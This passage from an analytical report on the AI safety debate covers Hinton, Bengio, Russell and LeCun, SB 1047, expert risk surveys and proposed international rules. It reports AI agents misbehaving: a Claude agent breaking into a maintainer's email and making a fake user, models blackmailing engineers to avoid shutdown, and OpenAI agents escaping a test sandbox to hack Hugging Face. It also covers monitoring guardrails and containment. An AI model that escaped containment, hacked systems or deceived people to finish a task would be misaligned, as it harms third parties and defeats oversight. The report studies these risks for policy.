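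Paul Christiano, who helped develop that method at OpenAI, gave the audience an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to complete a task. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to argue on its behalf and broke into the maintainer's email. This is better evidence than the analogy with children because the agent used deception and unauthorized access to complete an ordinary assignment, though one case can't show how often this happens. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

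### Hinton's estimates and proposals

Hinton has given several estimates of the danger:

- In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).
- Around the end of May 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to Puresource News.
- In October 2026 Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gave the same range for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

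These figures do not show a trend, because they cover different periods and a catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone. Even 10 percent is a million times Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century.

In 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they would care more about people than about themselves. Zhao (2025) quotes him as saying "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". Hinton argued that such a system would keep its instincts even if it could rewrite its own code, since most human mothers would not choose to lose theirs. That would solve the problem of a system too intelligent for people to supervise, but only if developers could install the instincts reliably, and nobody knows how to do that. LeCun would also build in empathy, along with submission to humans, but Hinton thinks people may have to give up on submission.

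Hinton argued in a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University that digital computation is superior to biological computation and makes superintelligent AI inevitable, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Living with Alien Beings* (2026). Three months earlier, he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he hopes a prohibition would delay such systems long enough for people to learn how to make them benevolent.

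### Bengio's case for precaution

Bengio has answered the skeptics at greater length than Hinton, mainly in two essays on his website. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he was 95 percent confident that it would take 5 to 20 years.

He also suggested a way to break the risk into parts, using four statements:

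- **A:** Within 10 years, a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI system.
- **B:** If so, someone will tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** Existing defenses will protect people even then.

The risk of catastrophe is roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). If A and B each have a probability of 50 percent, C 20 percent and D 80 percent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Someone who accepts the first three figures but has 99 percent confidence in the defenses gets 0.3 percent. Two people can use the formula to find where they disagree, but it doesn't make their inputs any more reliable.

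Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024) argues that when experts disagree about a possible catastrophe, those who see no danger should have "very strong evidence" for their view, because going without necessary precautions could do irreversible damage, which is worse than wasting time and money on unnecessary ones. He accepts that slower progress might delay a cure for cancer, but thinks this is worth it if the alternative is a real risk of everyone dying. His argument is strong for precautions that take little time or money, such as testing. As precautions become more drastic, their supporters also need to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay.

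He gives several reasons to doubt that the danger is remote. He writes that the harm a machine could do depends on its abilities and goals, not on whether it is conscious or has "true" intelligence. He also argues that a machine doesn't need every human skill to be dangerous. A system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and quickly build better systems, including better robots. This directly answers LeCun's point that AI still can't do what a ten-year-old can do.

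Bengio also doubts that companies will make their systems safe without regulation. Profit and safety sometimes conflict, and even a well-meaning developer can't list everything a system must not do, so the developer gives it a goal and an approximate description of unacceptable behavior. If the goal is hard to reach within those limits, the system may find actions that satisfy their wording but defeat their purpose, much as lawyers find loopholes for their clients.

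Bengio concedes that publishing open models has probably done more good than harm so far, because academics need models to study. But he thinks elected governments, rather than company executives, should decide when that changes. Some supporters of open models expect many well-behaved AI systems to defeat a few bad ones. He replies that this depends on whether defenders can respond in time, since an attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it before anyone had a cure.

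LeCun's worry about concentrated power applies to this position too, and Bengio shares it. Bengio would require the companies to put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards, and would give trusted researchers controlled access to models too dangerous to publish.

### AI that does not act

Bengio's research now focuses on AI that has no goals in the world. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments about AI safety for years but took them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He believes building non-agentic AI may be the first step toward safe agents.

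His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI to identify deceptive, self-preserving or harmful behavior by agents. Canada and Germany have announced up to C$300 million for it, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). The system is meant to explain and predict, much as a scientist does, without trying to bring anything about. Developers could use it as a guardrail:

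1. An agent proposes an action.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm.
3. If the probability is above a set limit, other software blocks the action.

The risk limit for each action would have to be very low. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk of harm just under one in 1,000, would cause about 10 harmful events a day. The risk estimates would also have to be accurate for unusual actions, which is the same difficulty as with LeCun's guardrails.

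Bengio wrote in his 2023 essay that people can easily turn a system without goals into an agent, as they did when they built Auto-GPT on top of OpenAI's models. If Scientist AI can predict the results of actions well, someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out that action. The design could make the developer's own system safer, but that safety would still depend on who had access to the system.

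### Russell and the burden of proof

Russell wants the developer of a dangerous technology to show that it is safe before the public has to bear the risk. Drugs and aircraft already stay off the market if nobody knows whether they are safe. A drug company must test a new medicine in the laboratory and then on volunteers, and a regulator examines the results before the company may sell it. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that its design meets safety standards before an airline can carry passengers in it.

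In July 2023 Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should have a kill switch that must be activated if they break into other computers or replicate themselves. He also wanted recalls of systems that break the rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said it would be no excuse for developers to argue that preventing such behavior is too difficult with current technology.

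The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe. Bengio cites it as an example of what drug companies did before the US Food and Drug Administration existed. But the agency already existed, and its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the American market by refusing to approve it. The case therefore supports approval before sale even more strongly than Bengio suggests.

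AI developers would find it harder to supply the proof. US aviation rules generally require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can't test that directly, because they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent sure of it. They rely instead on what they know about each component and how it fails. Developers have no comparable knowledge of a neural network. After a thousand tests without a dangerous result, they could be 95 percent sure only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent under similar conditions.

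Russell would answer that a developer who can't show that a system is safe should not release it. That standard is far stricter than the one in SB 1047, which would have left the developer to judge whether its model was safe enough to release. The comparison with medicines therefore supports a tougher law than the bill he backed in 2024.

### The letter of August 2024

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders on 7 August 2024. They called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and wrote that AI systems that might cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. Under the bill, companies would not need permission to train or release a model and would assess its risks themselves. They would not face strict liability, which means paying for a catastrophe even if they had taken proper care.

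This description was fair, although the letter emphasized self-assessment and left out the annual outside audits. The four professors especially valued the whistleblower protections, because employees had described "reckless" development at some companies. They would have preferred a federal law but thought Congress was deadlocked. They added that the Supreme Court had recently weakened federal agencies by ending *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

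Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied in their letter that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That does not follow, because a company has to pay for audits and legal advice even if the danger is imaginary. The professors' stronger argument was that the risks were uncertain but probable enough to justify testing.

They gave five reasons why the bill would not hold back innovation or drive start-ups away:

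- It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- The large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures.
- Europe and China had stricter rules.
- The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving away would not help.
- Basic safety checks would increase public confidence in AI.

The comparison with Europe holds up, since the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at a tenth of SB 1047's computation threshold and has no cost test. The first reason did not account for large-scale fine-tuning, which the bill then covered regardless of cost, and the last was a guess. The fourth has the same weakness as Wiener's argument, because the bill's text did not explicitly cover developers outside California. The letter was still right that no large company was likely to leave the California market over safety tests.

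### Whether the need became plainer within a year

The professors predicted that rejecting the bill would be "a historic mistake" and that this would become "even more evident within a year", when more capable models appeared. Newsom vetoed the bill, so their prediction was tested.

By August 2025 there was some evidence for the researchers' concerns. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. In July Hinton said that models were already trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, Digital Watch reported. Anthropic had seen this behavior in a test with a fictional company, which showed what a model might do but harmed nobody. No AI model had caused anything close to a critical harm.

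A few months later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs, found that developers had become better at training models to resist attacks, but that skilled attackers could still get past the safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

Much stronger evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that they used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet from their test environment, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google reported that Gemini had hacked three, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents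 to come unless changes are made* (2026).

The prediction was therefore right about the direction but about a year early. The incidents support some parts of SB 1047 more than others. Its best-known duty, to assess a model before release, would not have prevented an escape during testing, because the bill allowed developers to evaluate a model first. The rule on reporting safety incidents was more relevant because it could cover behavior like this, as was the duty to have a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before training began. None of the incidents came near the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks.

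### From a California bill to international demands

In October 2025 all three men signed the much more ambitious *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has 71,390 signatures.

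In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell describes this as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The first condition resembles drug approval, but the second does not, because regulators do not ask whether the public wants a new drug. The statement also does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, and its definition of superintelligence is unsettled. Hardin describes AI that outperforms all people at "most" cognitive tasks, which could arrive years before AI that does so at "essentially all" of them, the wording on the statement's own page.

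The institute published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent did not want a race to build it. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the current lack of regulation, so his figure would include people who had no opinion.

A prohibition would have to bind other countries, including China. Bengio argued in 2024 that neither side would benefit from a system that escaped control, because borders would not contain it. He suggested verifying a treaty through controls built into the advanced chips needed for training, which only a few companies can make. He admits that this would fail if much cheaper training methods appeared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues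 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out one possible treaty, which would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe applications.

On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in a narrower request. They asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The proposal came a month after six large companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The scientists said voluntary commitments were not enough. In the meantime they wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet, at least at first, and to accept independent oversight.

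| | SB 1047 | Statement of October 2025 | Letter of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models above set levels of computation and cost | Superintelligence | Models capable of cyberattacks |
| Main demand | Developers test their models and take reasonable care | No development until two conditions are met | Strict containment, independent oversight and incident reports |
| Who judges safety | The developer, with audits and possible lawsuits | Scientists and the public, by a method not yet defined | An international body sets the standards |
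| Incident reports | To California's Attorney General | None | To an international register, later public |

The 2026 letter goes further than SB 1047 on containment and disclosure, but it is far more modest than the 2025 statement. It responds to past failures and doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft it, told Nichols that the group had consulted both AI and security researchers (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. LeCun, who blames the failures on poor engineering, did not sign.

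The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that computer security will need years of work before it can reliably contain advanced models, and predicts more escapes unless AI development slows down. Disconnecting a model from the internet is a quicker way to contain it, but makes it harder to test how the model behaves on the tasks customers will give it.

### Probabilities that rest on judgment

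Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton has made bad ones. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still need radiologists. But he was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong. He also told the Guardian that people had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction only a few years before such agents appeared.

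Hinton mainly replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting a specific event. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The analogy shows why a 10 percent risk matters but gives no reason to believe the figure. It also leaves out the benefits of AI and the fact that others will keep developing it if only one country or company stops.

Bengio concedes more, writing that nobody has a quantitative model of how AI and society will develop, so the only numbers available are personal estimates. He trusts them about as much as economists' long-term forecasts and says they should not determine policy on their own. But he rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should decide what we do, because many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at several percent and many of the possible harms are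 finite. Huang's figure is also a judgment, and a much more confident one than Hinton's. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang says "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday.

The uncertainty in Hinton's estimate, like that in Ng's, matters little to the case for requiring model testing or incident reporting, because these duties also guard against smaller harms. The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence depends much more on whether Hinton's estimate is roughly right, because a ban would give up potentially enormous benefits.

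### Rules made too early

LeCun and others argue that nobody can write good safety rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In his 2023 essay, Bengio addressed a version of this objection, that nobody could have worked out rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. He used to think the same way about AI, but he wrote that AI was well past that stage because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users.

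He also argued that some rules work without detailed knowledge of the technology. International controls on biological weapons, for example, do not depend on which germ someone might use. Monitoring, reporting, audits and tests for dangerous abilities can apply to many kinds of AI. Waiting also has a drawback, because laws and treaties take years to negotiate.

Bengio acknowledges what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology gets harder to change as people come to understand its effects. In 2024 he proposed writing general principles into law and letting a regulator adapt the details, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does. He also suggested that nonprofits compete to design better tests.

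SB 1047 partly followed this approach by leaving the safety protocols to developers and the computation thresholds to a state agency. This reduced the risk of writing the wrong safeguards into law, though a regulator with so much discretion can make the rules harder for companies to predict. The objection applies more to the 2026 letter, which names a particular safeguard, disconnection from the internet. Its signatories propose this only for the short term, while an international body works out the standards.

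## Where the researchers disagree and what the evidence shows

The arguments over SB 1047 and later safety bills come down to five questions:

1. Will AI agents pursue harmful goals that nobody gave them?
2. How fast will current methods advance?
3. Should safety duties fall on the developers of AI models or on those who put them to particular uses?
4. Do open-weight models lower or raise the risk?
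5. Who should have to prove their case while the answers are uncertain?

Some researchers hold mixed positions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 but sees many real risks. Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 but called for legislation.

### Surveys of expert opinion

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median probability of about 5 percent for an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. Opinions varied widely, and Scher and colleagues note that 38 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

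The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, it had eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics work together on the question, a method called adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

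Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

A public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 changed few minds. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. They faced the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, who had recently called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). At the start, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk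 Debates (2023), the organizer, reported that 3 percent had changed their opinion by the end. The ticket buyers were not a representative sample of the public, but they had just heard both cases from leading researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answered in May and June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table compares the experts' estimates with the earlier ones.

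| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or something similarly bad, in the long run | About 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | 11 concerned participants, 11 skeptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, after slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
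| The same | AI experts | The same, after rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| The same | AI experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |

The event in the last row is the most relevant to bills like SB 1047, because the critical harms they cover are much closer in size to it than to extinction. Superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, gave it 70 percent, slightly more than the specialists did. The public gave it only 35 percent.

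*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 participants gave far more alarming estimates, judging that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but the answers are still hard to reconcile with the estimate of 62 percent for a smaller event by 2050.

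Such estimates are also very sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites one of the institute's 2023 surveys, in which asking a question differently changed the answers by a factor of 750,000. Differences between groups that answered the same question are more informative than any single percentage.

### Goals that nobody gave

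Hinton and Russell expect capable agents to seek resources and resist interruption, while LeCun attributes such failures to ordinary engineering mistakes. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI specialists. Their beliefs fell into two groups: that AI is a controllable tool, and that it is an agent people might not be able to control.

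Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
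| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

In this sample, the three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation but differed much more on whether people could still switch the machine off.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Hinton and Russell rely on this idea, which holds that agents with different goals will seek the same means. Field suggests that better explanations might change skeptics' minds, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and barely changed their views. The correlation may also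 exist partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where their hacking skills were being tested and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. Forlini reported that LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

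Good evidence supports this reading. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth (2026) that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect computers from the internet. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the company could release the models on time.

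Other specialists see a control problem. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doesn't think the agents developed malicious goals of their own. But he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while and that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find. In April, Anthropic had also disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have. A researcher eating lunch in a park found out when an email from the model arrived.

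LeCun points to the sandbox and Hobbhahn to the agents' attempt to escape. The break-in fits both readings because agents tried a forbidden route and the barriers failed to stop them. Suppose agents try to escape in one run out of 1,000 and a sandbox stops 99 percent of the attempts. In 100,000 runs, the company can expect 100 attempts and one escape. Training that made attempts ten times rarer would reduce the expected number of escapes to 0.1, and so would a sandbox that let through a tenth as many of them. Either change might have prevented the break-in, so the event alone can't show which problem is more serious.

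The two readings lead to different predictions. If LeCun is right, escapes should become rare once companies apply known security methods, even as models improve. If control is the deeper problem, more capable models will keep finding gaps that careful engineers have missed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which best practices are not good enough.

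Investigators could also learn more from the July incident itself. The Decoder describes what the evaluation group METR wants them to be able to do:

- run the same models again in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
- search the training data for similar behavior;
- remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes.

If the agents stopped once their instructions ruled out real targets, poor instructions would explain much of their behavior. If the training data often rewarded cheating, and a model trained without those examples behaved well, developers would have a fault they could fix. Hinton's argument would gain support if models with quite different training kept using forbidden methods as they became better planners, especially if they hid what they were doing. Some of this work has begun, with OpenAI giving investigators from Redwood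 Research, a safety research group, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

So far, the evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task is stronger than the evidence that they seek long-term power. In July the agents used harmful means to pursue a goal that OpenAI had given them. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a METR report from May 2026 found no sign that agents aimed to gain long-term power, and estimated that large-scale sabotage of a company would take human experts months to plan and carry out. But a law meant to prevent cyberattacks has to address rule-breaking by agents whether or not they ever seek long-term power.

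### The pace of progress

LeCun has made several predictions about language models that are specific enough to check. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer such questions.

Long mathematical proofs by AI also count against his argument that errors accumulate with every word. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science.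 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul six days later that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those fields are exceptions because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives a model clear feedback on millions of attempts. Few other fields offer anything similar, so a proof in computer science is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to tidy a kitchen.

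But the exception covers most of AI research, so the same systems could help develop other kinds of AI, including the world models LeCun favors. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

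Another of LeCun's predictions is open until January 2030. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system.

Forecasters as well as skeptics underestimated recent progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up to a forecasting contest in which both specialists and superforecasters had expected much slower advances. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to test results that AI systems then achieved.

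The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a more recent example. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, in hours of human expert work. On 20 April 2026 the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

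The same experts gave a 50 percent chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. In 2025, METR found that a similar measure, at 50 percent success, was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than ten months, by early 2027. The experts' forecast looks cautious unless progress slows sharply.

Agreement about AI's abilities would not end the dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

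LeCun's view would gain support if language models stopped improving at work that a computer can't check automatically, or if world models overtook them in robotics. It would lose support if systems built around language models began to do unfamiliar household tasks reliably, or made major discoveries in laboratory sciences. Whether he is right matters for regulation because the panel's experts think rapid progress makes a global catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

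### Developers or uses

Ng's position implies that rules on products can prevent most harm, while supporters of safety bills expect some of the worst harms to begin during development.

The July incident did begin there, and Booth writes that no law covers the security of models that companies use internally. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a wide group of researchers wrote that their field had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. This weakens the claim that companies will take known precautions without a legal duty, although it doesn't show which duty would work best.

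One incident does not show how all AI harm would occur. When asked how a major harm event would come about, the panel's forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Infrastructure errors often depend on how a power company or hospital installs and supervises a system, and Ng wants regulation to focus on such applications. A cyberattack can begin with a developer's test or a stolen model. Rules that covered only applications or only developers would therefore miss some of the harm these forecasters most often described.

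Surveys on regulation offer some support for rules on developers. In the Delphi study, experts placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on frontier developers and those who govern AI, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. In an earlier survey of more than 200 computer science professors, most wanted a new federal AI agency and only 16 percent preferred Congress, according to CoinGeek. Opponents of safety bills can also cite a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts. Most thought that AI governance was failing, and CFR reports that regulatory capture was among their main concerns. Respondents in these surveys were not asked to choose between two actual bills.

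Better incident data would help settle the question. If companies reported every serious failure, researchers could count how many began during development, how many in a customer's product and how many with deliberate misuse. If a large majority began in customers' products, that would support Ng's position. Nobody can do this count now because, as Booth explains, the laws in California and New York require reports only about much larger dangers than the one at Hugging Face.

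Marcus expects the employees' ignored warnings to become the main evidence if anyone sues OpenAI over the attacks. If lawsuits made companies pay in full for such damage, and the companies then made their tests stricter, the venture investors would have a better case that existing law is enough.

### Open-weight models

LeCun expects open models to improve safety because more people can examine them and find faults. Bengio expects open models beyond some level of ability to do more harm than good. Both may be right about different models.

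One useful measure of an open model's danger is its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not measure marginal risk. If a library book already answers a dangerous question, a test showing that an open model can answer it too is little evidence of added risk.

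The events of July 2026 gave both sides new arguments. The agents ran on closed models, one of them unreleased, so keeping the models closed did not protect Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI had a powerful model with its safeguards off, while Hugging Face had to defend itself with whatever was available. On the other hand, OpenAI could stop its own agents, but it could not have stopped agents running on other people's copies of a published model.

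Researchers could test the question directly by giving similar groups of people a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would use an open model without safeguards, a second would use a closed model with safeguards, and a third would use only a search engine. If the first group did no better than the others, there would be little reason to restrict the open model. For cybersecurity, they would also have to measure how much the open model helps defenders, and how soon.

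Better safeguards could change the answer as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for a set of small open models. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens. They could still use such information if someone put it in a prompt, so the method would hinder a novice more than an expert. If it also works for frontier models, LeCun and Bengio might be able to agree on conditions for publishing them.

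### The burden of proof

LeCun and Ng place the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe, while Bengio and Russell place it on those who build powerful systems. More data alone will not settle this, because they disagree about what to do until the data arrive.

In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed to the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

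A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that this last difference followed from the first, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another commenter answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of all five is only 33 percent.

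The concerned participants, however, said that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depends on five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of survival is about 33 percent. Both arguments use the same arithmetic, so the result depends on which outcome one treats as the default.

Evidence from the next few years is unlikely to resolve the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best questions in the study was whether METR or a similar body would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median forecasters by only about 1.2 percentage points. Skeptics said that real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would shift their views most, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.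 Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers changed their minds.

Lawmakers therefore have to act without agreement on the probability. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent would mean about 9.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. Many of them found their own forecasts worryingly high.

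## Whether financial interests explain the positions

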